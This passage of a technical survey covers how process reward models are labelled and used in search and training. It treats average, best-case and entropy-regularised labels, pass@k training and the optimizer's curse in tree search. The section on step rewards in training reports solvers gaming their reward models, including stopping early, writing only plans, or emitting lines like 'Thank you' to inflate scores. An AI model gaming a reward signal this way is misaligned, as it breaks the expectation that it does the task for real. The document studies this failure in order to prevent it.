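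A later comparison supports giving credit for progress when the task is detecting errors. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, trained the same 4B model on different labels for 80,000 solutions. Average-success labels from eight rollouts by an 8B model gave an F1 of 27.7 on ProcessBench. Adding the progress of a 1.5B prover, measured with four rollouts, raised it to 36.6. The gain was 16.6 points on grade-school problems but only 5.0 on MATH, and some of it may come from the additional rollouts.

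### A formula with adjustable optimism

Zhang, Wang and colleagues change the formula instead of the prover. Their *entropy-regularised label* is

r = (1/η) ln[mean of e^(ηz)],

where z is 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one, the mean runs over the rollouts, and η is a positive number that sets the optimism. If a share a of the rollouts succeeds, this becomes

r = (1/η) ln(1 − a + a·e^η).

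When η is close to 0, e^η is about 1 + η and the logarithm is about aη, so r approaches a, the average label. When η is very large and a is above 0, the term a·e^η dominates and r is about 1 + (ln a)/η, which approaches 1. If no rollout succeeds, r is 0 for every η. So r approaches the best-case label as η grows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used η = 2 and η = 10, both shown in the table, in their main experiments.

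| Share of successes | Average label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Best-case label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/16 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |

The formula comes from a common way to train language models, which rewards success but penalizes the model for moving away from its initial behaviour. The penalty is 1/η times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The label is the highest reward, net of this penalty, that the model could reach from the prefix. For example, with a = 1/4 and η = 2, the best trade-off raises the success probability to 0.71 with a penalty of 0.23, so the label is 0.48. This label is therefore optimistic about what training could make of the model, unlike the best-case label, which is optimistic about what repeated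 tries could achieve.

The label can look pessimistic. Zhang, Wang and colleagues show that rollouts from the optimally trained model give the label's value through the formula −(1/η) ln[mean of e^(−ηz)], which gives failures extra weight.

Near p = 0, the label with η = 2 rises about 3.2 times as fast as p, much like a best-case label from three rollouts. Near p = 1, the three-rollout label is flat, but the η = 2 label still rises 0.43 times as fast as p, so it preserves more of the differences between easy prefixes.

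But unlike the average label, it is biased when the number of rollouts is small. For p = 0.05 and η = 10, the formula gives 0.70 with the true success probability p in place of a. With 16 rollouts, the number that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used, there is a 44% chance that all of them fail, and the expected label is only 0.42.

In the experiments, the new label usually performed best, by small margins. When PRMs with 3 billion parameters chose among 64 solutions on MATH500, the new label gave 41.9% accuracy, 0.8 points higher than best-case labels. That gap was no larger than the standard deviations over five runs. When PRMs selected training data for the solvers, the new label beat the better of the average and best-case labels by 0.5 to 1.0 points in all four comparisons. The new label also had a tunable setting, which the other two lack.

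The best value of η was 1 or 2 on MATH and 15 on GSM8K, so labels closer to the average worked better on MATH, the harder dataset. One would expect the opposite if best-case labels were better guides to correctness on hard questions. How optimistic a label should be evidently depends on more than difficulty.

Optimistic labels may also compensate for a weak completer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained PRMs on rollouts from a DeepSeek model that solves 42.8% of MATH problems, then used them to choose among solutions generated by a stronger model that solves 66.2% of MATH500. Average labels are too low for prefixes that only the stronger model can finish. With four candidates, accuracy was 67.5% with average labels, 69.2% with best-case labels and 69.1% with the entropy-regularised label. With 64 candidates, it was 68.3%, 68.8% and 70.4%, respectively.

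### Ratios and log-probabilities

*GenPRM* also measures progress, but as a ratio. It labels a step good if the success rate after the step is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 therefore counts as much as a fall from 0.80 to 0.40, although the absolute drop is only an eighth as large. Ratios of small success rates are noisy, so the method uses 128 rollouts per step on the hardest questions and 32 on the easiest.

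On ProcessBench, PRMs trained with this rule reached an F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for the best-case rule and at most 74.3 for rules based on the difference. With a stricter threshold of 1.0, F1 fell to 72.3. Sampling noise can explain the fall. If a sound step leaves the success probability at 0.5 and each estimate uses 64 rollouts, the measured ratio is below 1.0 almost half the time but below 0.8 only about 11% of the time. However, under a lenient threshold such as 0.8, a solution can lose 15% of its remaining success probability at each of ten steps, or 80% in total, without any step failing the test.

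These scores are weaker evidence about the labels themselves than they seem. The developers' consensus filtering removed about half the data, so the choice of rule mainly affected which solutions remained, as in the Qwen team's comparison.

Lee and colleagues compute their own label, *contrastive pointwise mutual information*, without rollouts, from the probabilities that a language model assigns to answers with and without the step in its input. Let g be the increase in the log-probability of the right answer when the step is added, and let w be the average increase for several plausible wrong answers. The label is based on g − w, so a step scores well if it makes the right answer more likely relative to the wrong ones.

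When the label left out the wrong answers and used g alone, the PRM was worse than chance at ranking correct steps above faulty ones, because a step can make the right answer more likely without being sound. With g − w, it ranked them correctly 76.5% of the time, about the same as with average labels (75.9%). Its ProcessBench F1 was 34.6, between the 27.7 for average labels and the 36.6 for the progress label. Labelling took 84% less time than with average labels.

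The method measures how likely the model is to state the answer immediately, which differs from the chance of reaching it by further reasoning. Lee and colleagues found the label noisy on early steps, when the answer is still many steps away. A hybrid method that uses rollouts to label the first step reached 36.8.

### Matching the label to the number of tries

The K-try formula suggests computing the label from as many rollouts as the deployed system will have tries. If the system will make K independent tries from a prefix and can recognise a right answer, its chance of success equals the expected best-case label from K rollouts by the same model, so the label has no optimism bias.

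The number of tries can change which prefix is better. Suppose prefixes of one type always have p = 0.3, while half of the prefixes of another type have p = 0.8 and the rest have p = 0, and the PRM gives both halves the same score. The second type is better with one try, at 0.40 against 0.30, but the first is better with eight, at 0.94 against 0.50. A PRM trained on average labels would score the second type higher, and converting its scores with the K-try formula would not change the order. A PRM trained on best-case labels from eight rollouts would score the first type higher, which is the correct order for eight tries.

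The matching label depends on the number of tries from the prefix, which may be much smaller than the number per question. A system that samples 64 complete solutions usually continues each prefix only once, so the matching label for most prefixes has K = 1. For a beam search that samples several next steps from each prefix it keeps, the matching K is somewhere between 1 and the number of tries per question.

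The closest test on step evaluators, by Setlur and colleagues, does not support the rule of matching the label to the budget. Best-of-4 remained the best prover as the beam grew. Matching a large budget would also make the label nearly useless for ranking, because with 512 tries even a prefix with p = 0.01 succeeds 99.4% of the time.

Most of the evidence on matching comes from training the solver itself for *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that training should account for how the deployed system samples and selects answers. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) adds that people often prompt a model several times and look for a good response, so rewarding single answers does not fit how they use it.

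Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, tested matching directly. They trained Gemma2-9B on MATH for different values of k and then measured its success, in per cent, with different numbers of tries:

| Trained for | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| k = 2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 |
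| k = 8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 |

The matching k gave the best result in every column, and the same was true for Llama3.1-8B. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) found a similar pattern in *Compute Aligned Training* when they fine-tuned a 7B Mistral model on MATH answers. Training for 64 tries raised the 64-try success rate from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered single-try accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%.

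The loss on single tries follows from how training weights the questions. For reinforcement learning, Ousherovitch and Tewari weight the training signal from a question by N(1 − p)^(N−1), where p is the chance of solving it in one try. The same multiplier applies to credit under a best-of-K prover. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a toy example with one easy question (p = 0.86) and one hard question (p = 0.10). For ten tries, the weights are about 3.9 for the hard question and 0.0000002 for the easy one. The changes that would help the two questions are almost opposite, so a training step that raises pass@10 lowers single-try success.

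Other experiments contradict a literal reading of the rule. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used 64 rollouts per prompt to train a model that would be deployed with many more. Their method extrapolates from the highest scores among the 64 to a target number of tries. When the deployed model chose the best of 512 responses, training with a target of 128 improved its score by 1.52 points over a standard method, while the matching target of 512 improved it by only 0.46. They attribute this to the small number of rollouts, which makes estimates of rare high scores unreliable. A developer who computes labels from a few rollouts has the same problem.

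Training a model to succeed in many tries can also improve its results with a single try. In one experiment by Ousherovitch and Tewari, a model generated proteins and was trained on a reward with two peaks, a modest one that was easy to find and a higher one that was hard to find. Standard training settled on the modest peak. The model trained for the best of eight tries found the higher peak and scored 9.82 with a single try, against 3.18 for standard training. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rewarding success in k tries increased exploration, which then improved the model's ability to exploit what it had found. Walder and Karkhanis improved both single-try and k-try success by changing k during training.

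A better training method can also raise the success rate for any number of tries. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compared three methods on a 1.7B model, and its own method had the highest success rate both with one try (46.6%) and with 32 (73.9%).

When the number of tries is unknown, a developer can spread the weight over many values of k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a family of training objectives that ranges from expected success, p, towards its logarithm, log p, as the number of samples grows. *RL2ML* (2026) writes these objectives as the sum

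pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@T/T,

where T is the number of samples per question. As T grows, the gradient of this sum approaches that of log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the approach matched or beat existing methods in every model and task it tested, and was up to 20 times as efficient when the model had many tries. A developer could build a step label from the same weighted sum, which would separate hard prefixes without committing to one K.

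All these formulas assume independent attempts. *Learning to Correct* (2026) instead trains a model to make attempts in sequence, where each attempt can draw on the earlier ones and their results. The chance of success within K attempts is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K), where pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all earlier attempts have failed. K independent rollouts understate this chance if the model learns from its failures and overstate it if the model repeats its mistakes. Labels for such a model need rollouts that include the whole sequence of attempts.

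## How choosing the highest score adds to optimism

A step's score can overstate its success probability for two reasons. The first is the label's definition. With best-case labels from eight rollouts, even a perfectly trained PRM scores a prefix with p = 0.1 at 0.57. The second is selection, because a system that keeps the highest of several noisy scores tends to pick a candidate whose score is too high. Average labels avoid the first problem but not the second.

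Smith and Winkler (2006) named the second effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about decision analysis, where an organisation estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

### Eight equally good steps

Suppose a solver proposes eight next steps, each with p = 0.5, and the completer runs eight rollouts from each. Each step's average label has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Let F(k) be the chance of at most k successes in eight rollouts. The highest of the eight counts is at most k only if all eight counts are, which has probability F(k)⁸. The expected highest count is therefore

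[1 − F(0)⁸] + [1 − F(1)⁸] + … + [1 − F(7)⁸] ≈ 5.97,

and 5.97/8 is about 0.75. The winning step looks like 0.75 but succeeds half the time.

Choosing the highest-scoring step does no harm here, because all eight steps are equally good. Trusting its score can cause harm, for instance if someone skips a check because the step seems safe. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of rollouts. The highest score averages 0.89 among 64 such steps, and 0.59 among eight steps with 64 rollouts each.

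The expected disappointment also shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values. In units of the estimates' standard deviation, the expected disappointment is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 73% to 98%. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). The original article gave 0.22 for the disappointment at a spacing of 1.

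*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for a system that proposes K changes to itself, measures them and keeps the best. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured effects, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is σκ, of which h²σκ is real and (1 − h²)σκ is luck. For the eight steps, h² is 0, σ is 0.18 and κ is 1.42, so the whole lead of 0.25 is luck.

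A cut-off also inflates scores, even with a single candidate. Suppose a change has a true effect of −e and the measurement error has standard deviation e. If the system accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the mean error among accepted changes is 1.53e, so a harmful change looks, on average, like an improvement of 0.53e. The same happens in a search that keeps every step scoring above a cut-off.

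### Definition and selection together

The next table shows how the two sources combine when all eight candidates have the same success probability and the completer runs eight rollouts from each.

| p of all eight | Average label, expected | Average label, winner | Best-case label, expected | Best-case label, winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

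At p = 0.1, the winner's best-case label is too high by 0.90, of which 0.47 comes from the definition and 0.43 from selection. The winner's average label is too high by only 0.16, all from selection. At p = 0.5, the best-case label's error comes entirely from the definition, because nearly every candidate already has the label 1.

When the candidates differ in quality, the best-case label can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose that 4 of 64 candidates have p = 0.6 and the other 60 have p = 0.05. With eight rollouts each, almost all of the 4 good candidates get a best-case label of 1, but so do about 20 of the 60 poor ones. The labels do not distinguish among these 24 candidates, so the system has to pick one at random. The expected success probability of its pick is

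(4 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.05) / 24 ≈ 0.14.

That is better than the 0.08 from choosing at random among all 64, but far below 0.6. Choosing by the average label finds a candidate with p = 0.6 more than 99.9% of the time. The chosen candidate's average label is about 0.77, so selection still inflates the estimate by 0.17.

More candidates would not help the best-case rule. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that submits a random candidate from those a verifier accepts. If a share g of candidates is good and the verifier accepts good ones with probability τ and bad ones with probability f, the chance that an accepted candidate is good is

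τg / [τg + f(1 − g)].

Success cannot exceed this limit, however many candidates the system samples. Here g = 1/16, τ is nearly 1 and f = 0.34, so the limit is 17%. With 640 candidates in the same proportions, the expected p would still be about 0.14.

### What a perfect predictor would choose

The example uses raw labels, but a PRM does not output them. A perfect predictor of the best-case label would score the good candidates 0.999 and the poor ones 0.34, so it would always choose a good one. It would rank all candidates in the same order as p, so the optimistic definition harms the choice only when combined with error.

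How much damage a given error does depends on where the candidates lie. Suppose a trained PRM's scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, whichever label it learned from. It compares two prefixes and keeps the one with the higher score:

| Success probabilities | Right choice, average labels | Right choice, best-case labels (K = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.1 | 87% | nearly 100% |
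| 0.6 and 0.9 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Best-case labels make the choice between the two hard prefixes safer, if the PRM can learn both labels equally well, but they make the choice between the two easy ones random.

A perfect predictor of the average label also avoids the optimizer's curse. Its score is the mean success probability of all prefixes it cannot distinguish. If it scores a prefix 0.7, the expected success probability is 0.7, even if the system picked that prefix because its score was the highest. This holds only if the candidates resemble the training data, and the more candidates a search examines, the more likely it is to find an unusual one that the PRM scores wrongly.

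### The same error in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem decades before language models. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action it receives a reward r, arrives in a new state s′ and moves its estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and γ is a discount on later rewards. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, attribute Q-learning's overestimation to this maximum, citing Smith and Winkler. A search tree that gives each node the highest estimate among its children has the same bias.

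The bias accumulates because the inflated maximum becomes part of the estimate for the previous state. Suppose no action earns a reward, each state offers eight actions leading to the same next state, and every estimate has independent noise with standard deviation 0.1. Taking the maximum adds 0.14 on average at the last decision. One decision earlier, all eight estimates are too high by 0.14, and the maximum adds another 0.14. Without discounting, the estimate ten decisions before the end is 1.4, although the true value is zero. Rollout labels avoid this accumulation because each rollout continues to an actual result instead of stopping at another estimate.

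### Remedies and the good options they miss

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation about options of that kind and so pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. Suppose the prior is equivalent to four successes and four failures. A step with six successes in eight rollouts then scores (6 + 4)/(8 + 8) = 0.625 instead of 0.75. If all steps have the same prior and the same number of rollouts, their order does not change, so the highest-scoring step is the same as with the raw average. With unequal numbers of rollouts the order can change, and if the prior is too low, an exceptional step with few rollouts will be missed.

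**The double estimator** uses half the results to choose the winner and the other half to estimate the winner's value, so luck in the first half does not inflate the estimate. Nguyen, Barrett and Jun (2025), in *HAVER*, trace the method to van Hasselt (2010) and note that its estimate of the best option's value is always biased downwards. The choice is also less reliable because it uses only half the evidence. Between two steps with p = 0.8 and p = 0.5, eight rollouts per step identify the better one 90% of the time, but four per step do so only 81% of the time.

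*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this kind of split to check whether a prompt optimizer had discarded its best prompts. Picking the best of 5 to 17 candidates and scoring it on the same test data would have exaggerated the loss from discarding prompts. Choosing on one half of the data and scoring on the other, averaged over 200 splits in both directions, gave a loss of −0.001, practically zero.

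Splitting the data removes only errors that differ between the halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that spurious gains can survive when one model chooses a policy and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. Two PRMs trained on different halves of the same rollout dataset could both score confident wording too highly, in which case the second would repeat the first one's error.

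**The minimum of two critics** also needs two estimates of every option. It keeps the lower estimate for each option and chooses the option where that estimate is highest. An option then looks much better than it is only if both estimates are too high by chance. But the correction does not adapt to the number of options. With p = 0.5 and four rollouts per critic, the method reports on average 0.36 for a single step, which is too low, and 0.65 for the best of eight, which is too high. It also penalises disagreement between the critics, so a good but unusual step that they score 0.9 and 0.4 loses to a mediocre step that both score 0.5.

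Choosing by **lower confidence bound** means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate and then picking the highest result. If one step succeeds in three of three rollouts and another in 48 of 64, the first has the higher average, but the lower ends of their 95% Wilson intervals are 0.44 and 0.63, so the rule picks the second. If the first step's true success probability is 0.95, the rule has missed the better option because that step had too few rollouts. When every option has the same number of rollouts, the version Nguyen and colleagues analyse subtracts the same allowance from each, so it makes the same choice as the plain average.

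**HAVER**, short for "head averaging", estimates the value of the best option without having to identify it. It works in three steps:

1. It finds the option with the highest lower confidence bound, called the pivot.
2. It collects every option whose average is at least the pivot's lower bound, leaving out those with much less data than the pivot.
3. It averages the results of the collected options, weighted by the amount of data on each.

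Nguyen and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the method's squared error is as low as if the best option were known, and lower still when many options are nearly as good. The method beat the earlier ones in their experiments with Q-learning and tree search.

Applying the methods to the same rollouts shows the drawbacks of each correction. Each step gets eight rollouts, which the double estimator and the two-critic method each split into two sets of four.

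| Method | Expected estimate, eight steps with p = 0.5 | Expected estimate, two steps with p = 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the best step | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Highest average | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Double estimator | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Minimum of two critics | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Highest lower confidence bound | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| HAVER | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The plain maximum does worst when all steps are equal and best when one clearly stands out. After eight rollouts, HAVER's published confidence intervals are so wide, even rescaled for results of 0 or 1, that it averages both steps in the second pair and gives 0.65. In the example with 64 candidates, it would need roughly 900 rollouts per candidate to separate the good ones from the rest. HAVER suits agents that collect thousands of samples that each take little compute better than it suits labels from a handful of long rollouts.

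### What happens as search widens

The more candidates a search considers, the more strongly it selects for high scores, so an imperfect evaluator should help less and less. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested this with a 7B Qwen solver and the Qwen team's 7B process reward model (PRM) on 23 sets of problems. Choosing the best of eight complete solutions by their last score gave 72.7% accuracy. Beam search gave about 72% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, although both generated considerably more text. A greedy search that kept the best candidate at every step reached 71.6% with six candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. At least one of eight sampled solutions was right for 79.8% of problems, so better selection could have raised accuracy.

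Cinquin and colleagues attribute the problem to unreliable scores for early steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because if half of a prefix's continuations succeed, even a perfectly accurate score for the prefix can't be used to predict which ones will. The failure of wider greedy search is stronger evidence against the scores than this decline.

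In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found that whether wider beams help depends on the evaluator. They compared scoring by Math-Shepherd's PRM with scoring by the solver's own perplexity on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. At width 1 there is no selection, and at width 4 the search keeps 4 of 16 candidates at each step.

| Solver | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 |
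|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 75.1% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% | 65.4% | 59.7% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 38.5% |

They explain the contrast with a model in which one candidate is right, n − 1 are wrong, the right one is better by Δ, and every score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The highest wrong score is inflated by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This exceeds Δ once n is larger than

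1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²),

and beyond that point they expect search to degrade performance.

The model doesn't support that last step. Equal, independent noise makes search less useful but never worse than choosing at random, because the right candidate has the highest expected score and so is always more likely to score highest than any single wrong one. With Δ = σ, the formula gives a limit of fewer than three candidates, yet with 64 candidates the right one still scores highest about 11% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random pick.

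Accuracy falls only if scoring errors favour particular wrong candidates. Suppose a PRM scores right solutions at 0.95, but 1% of candidates are wrong solutions with a feature that raises their score to 0.99. The chance that at least one of these wrong solutions appears is 8% among 8 candidates, 47% among 64 and 99% among 512. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy first rises, because the pool is more likely to contain a right solution, and then falls sharply.

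Several experiments show this rise and fall with evaluators of complete answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used reward models to choose among answers to grade-school problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose among computer programs. The true quality of its choices peaked near 512 candidates, then declined, while choosing programs by running them kept improving the results up to 2,048 candidates.

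For step evaluators, the clearest decline is in coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search guided by a PRM with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. On grade-school problems, beam search was more than 20 points ahead with one finished solution, but it was behind with 16 and trailed by about 5 points with 32. On competition problems, beam search with one solver trailed by 12 points at the easiest level and 44 at the second hardest. When the number of finished solutions was fixed at eight, generating more candidates per selection did not raise coverage and sometimes lowered it.

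Beam search is at a disadvantage on coverage because its finished solutions often share their first steps. One early mistake by the evaluator can remove every good solution path at once, which cannot happen with independent samples. For a user who needs a single answer, the comparison at one solution, where search won, matters more.

Yu, Li and Wang attribute 77% to 89% of the failures of search guided by a value model to selection, meaning that valid candidates were available but the search discarded them all. They count a candidate as valid if at least one of 4 or 16 rollouts from it succeeds, which is a best-case label. With 16 rollouts, a candidate whose rollouts each succeed with probability p = 0.05 counts as valid 56% of the time, though discarding such a weak candidate is hardly a mistake. The percentages therefore probably overstate the share of failures caused by the evaluator.

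### Making search less dependent on the top score

One way to limit the damage is to select candidates partly at random. When Yu, Li and Wang drew candidates with probabilities based on their scores instead of always keeping the highest, the search kept a valid candidate more often. The gain reached 6 points on competition problems and 11 on problems harder than those in training.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) keeps a set of prefixes that balances high scores with diversity. Similar prefixes are likely to share the PRM's errors, so a varied set is less likely to fail all at once. The method improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average without retraining anything. However, it gives some places in the set to lower-scoring prefixes even when the PRM is right.

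Another approach lets the search go back. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how small errors add up even when a system samples in proportion to the scores instead of taking the maximum. In its example, every string of the letters *a* and *b* is valid and equally likely, but the evaluator overrates each prefix ending in *a* by a small factor. With a factor of 1.1, the system writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, that makes about 240 too many, nearly five standard deviations above the correct mean. The paper's algorithm moves through the tree of partial texts and sometimes deletes its last step. It enters an overrated prefix more often but also backs out of it more often, so the errors largely cancel.

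For complete answers, Yu, Wu and Block subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and use its prediction error on a new answer as the penalty. On grade-school problems, this raised accuracy with 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%. But the penalty without the reward score reached 80.3%, and on the other two benchmarks it did better than the combination. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing typical answers, and a rule like that will reject a correct solution that uses an unusual approach.

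Testing the highest-scoring candidates can help correct the evaluator's errors. In a ten-round experiment, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* ran the 32 programs that the verifier ranked highest in each round and added the results to the verifier's training data. The true quality of the top choices rose from 0.154 to 0.306, but fell to 0.125 when the verifier was left unchanged. Selection favors candidates that the evaluator overrates, so their test results are especially useful for correcting it.

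### Step rewards in training

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on an evaluator than search does, because the solver changes to produce whatever earns a high score. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools, rewarding both its steps and its final result. After update 30, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The model continued to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. With that change, the score on one of the four task types rose by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone. On the other three, the two methods did about equally well.

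The labels used to train a PRM affect how soon such exploitation begins. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a solver exploited a PRM trained without human labels much later than one trained on PRM800K labels. They then trained a third PRM with the standard supervised method, but on labels generated by the first PRM. The most trivial exploitation disappeared, which suggests that the labels contributed to it, not only the training method.

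### Crediting a solution by its weakest step

In reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is normally the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this summing is the main reason solvers exploit PRMs. They propose *min-form credit assignment*, in which every step up to and including the one with the lowest reward gets that reward as its credit, and later steps get zero. This method takes the minimum over the steps of one solution, whereas a worst-case label takes it over several rollouts from one prefix.

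Consider a solution with five steps, in which a PRM gives good steps positive rewards and the faulty fourth step a negative one:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| Credit by sum | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Credit by minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards strongly encourages the opening steps of a failed solution. If those steps contain general remarks about the problem, the solver can raise its total by writing more of them, and Cheng and colleagues observed models that only planned and never solved anything. When the score is the minimum reward instead, extra good steps don't raise it. Cheng and colleagues use a smooth version of the minimum, which multiplies each reward by a weight and puts most of the weight on the lowest rewards. They leave the rest of the training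 code unchanged.

They trained a 7B Qwen mathematics model with a PRM based on human labels. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the minimum reward instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved model from this method averaged about 48%, the same as a model trained only on checks of the final answer. The minimum method reached a given accuracy in about 30% as many steps as training on final-answer checks.

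The minimum has a different weakness, because adding a step can lower it but never raise it. A solver can therefore protect its score by stopping early. In the example, ending after step 3 would give a minimum of 0.9. Around training step 270, the model began to exploit the PRM, and step rewards rose while correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues describe failures of this kind in which the solver writes "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a line can't reflect that no solution follows.

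Giving the solver true answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain comes from one contest with only 40 questions, so the evidence is stronger for the effect on stability than for the effect on accuracy.

This method works better with a PRM that judges whether each step is correct than with one that predicts success. A PRM trained on average labels predicts success, so it gives a low score to a sound but difficult opening, as with solution A in the earlier example. Min-form credit would then treat that opening as the weakest step and give no credit to the later steps that overcame the difficulty.

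## Best, average and worst case inside a search tree

Min-form credit combines the step scores of a single solution, while a search tree combines the results of many solutions that share their early steps. A rollout or a trained evaluator gives a value to each node at the bottom of the tree, and a backup rule then computes each parent's value from its children's values. If the rule takes the maximum, a node is good when at least one next step is good, as with a best-case label. The mean corresponds to the average label and the minimum to the worst-case label. A rollout label applies one of these rules once per prefix, but a tree applies a rule at every level.

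Suppose every result at the bottom of the tree is 0 or 1. If each parent node takes the maximum of its children's values, the top node's value is 1 when any result is 1. If each parent takes the mean, weighted by the children's visit counts, the top node's value is the share of results that are 1. If each parent takes the minimum, a single 0 makes the top node's value 0. Using one of these rules throughout therefore gives the top node the best-case, average or worst-case label for all the results. A tree can also use different rules at different nodes, and many problems need this.

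### Why the mean is too low and the maximum too high

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation follows promising steps to the edge of the tree, adds a node, continues to a result and updates every node on its path. The common version, UCT, chooses the step with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the step's mean result so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the node and c is a constant. The second term is large for steps that the search has rarely tried, so the search never abandons a step completely.

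A node's mean in such a tree differs from the average label of a fixed completer because the search visits better steps more often as it gathers results. Suppose a node has two next steps worth 0.8 and 0.2. If both get equal visits, the node's mean is 0.5. Once the better step has 95% of the visits, the mean is 0.77. It approaches the maximum, 0.8, but early visits to the poor step keep it lower for a long time.

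Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) measured this error in Crazy Stone, a program that played Go on a 9 × 9 board. Using the maximum causes the opposite error, called the optimizer's curse, which is worst when there are many moves and few simulations.

Coulom took 1,500 positions from games the program had played against itself and ran about 524,000 simulations from each. Each time the number of simulations doubled, he compared each rule's value with a reference value from twice as many simulations. The table gives the errors in points of the final score. The typical error is the root mean squared error.

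| Simulations | Mean rule: average error | Maximum: average error | Mixture: average error | Mean rule: typical error | Maximum: typical error | Mixture: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | −1.43 | 6.44 | 41.70 | 5.29 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | +0.13 | 6.26 | 9.48 | 3.06 |
| 8,192 | −0.62 | +1.47 | +0.32 | 2.23 | 2.78 | 1.85 |
| 65,536 | −0.50 | +0.23 | +0.01 | 2.03 | 1.83 | 1.70 |
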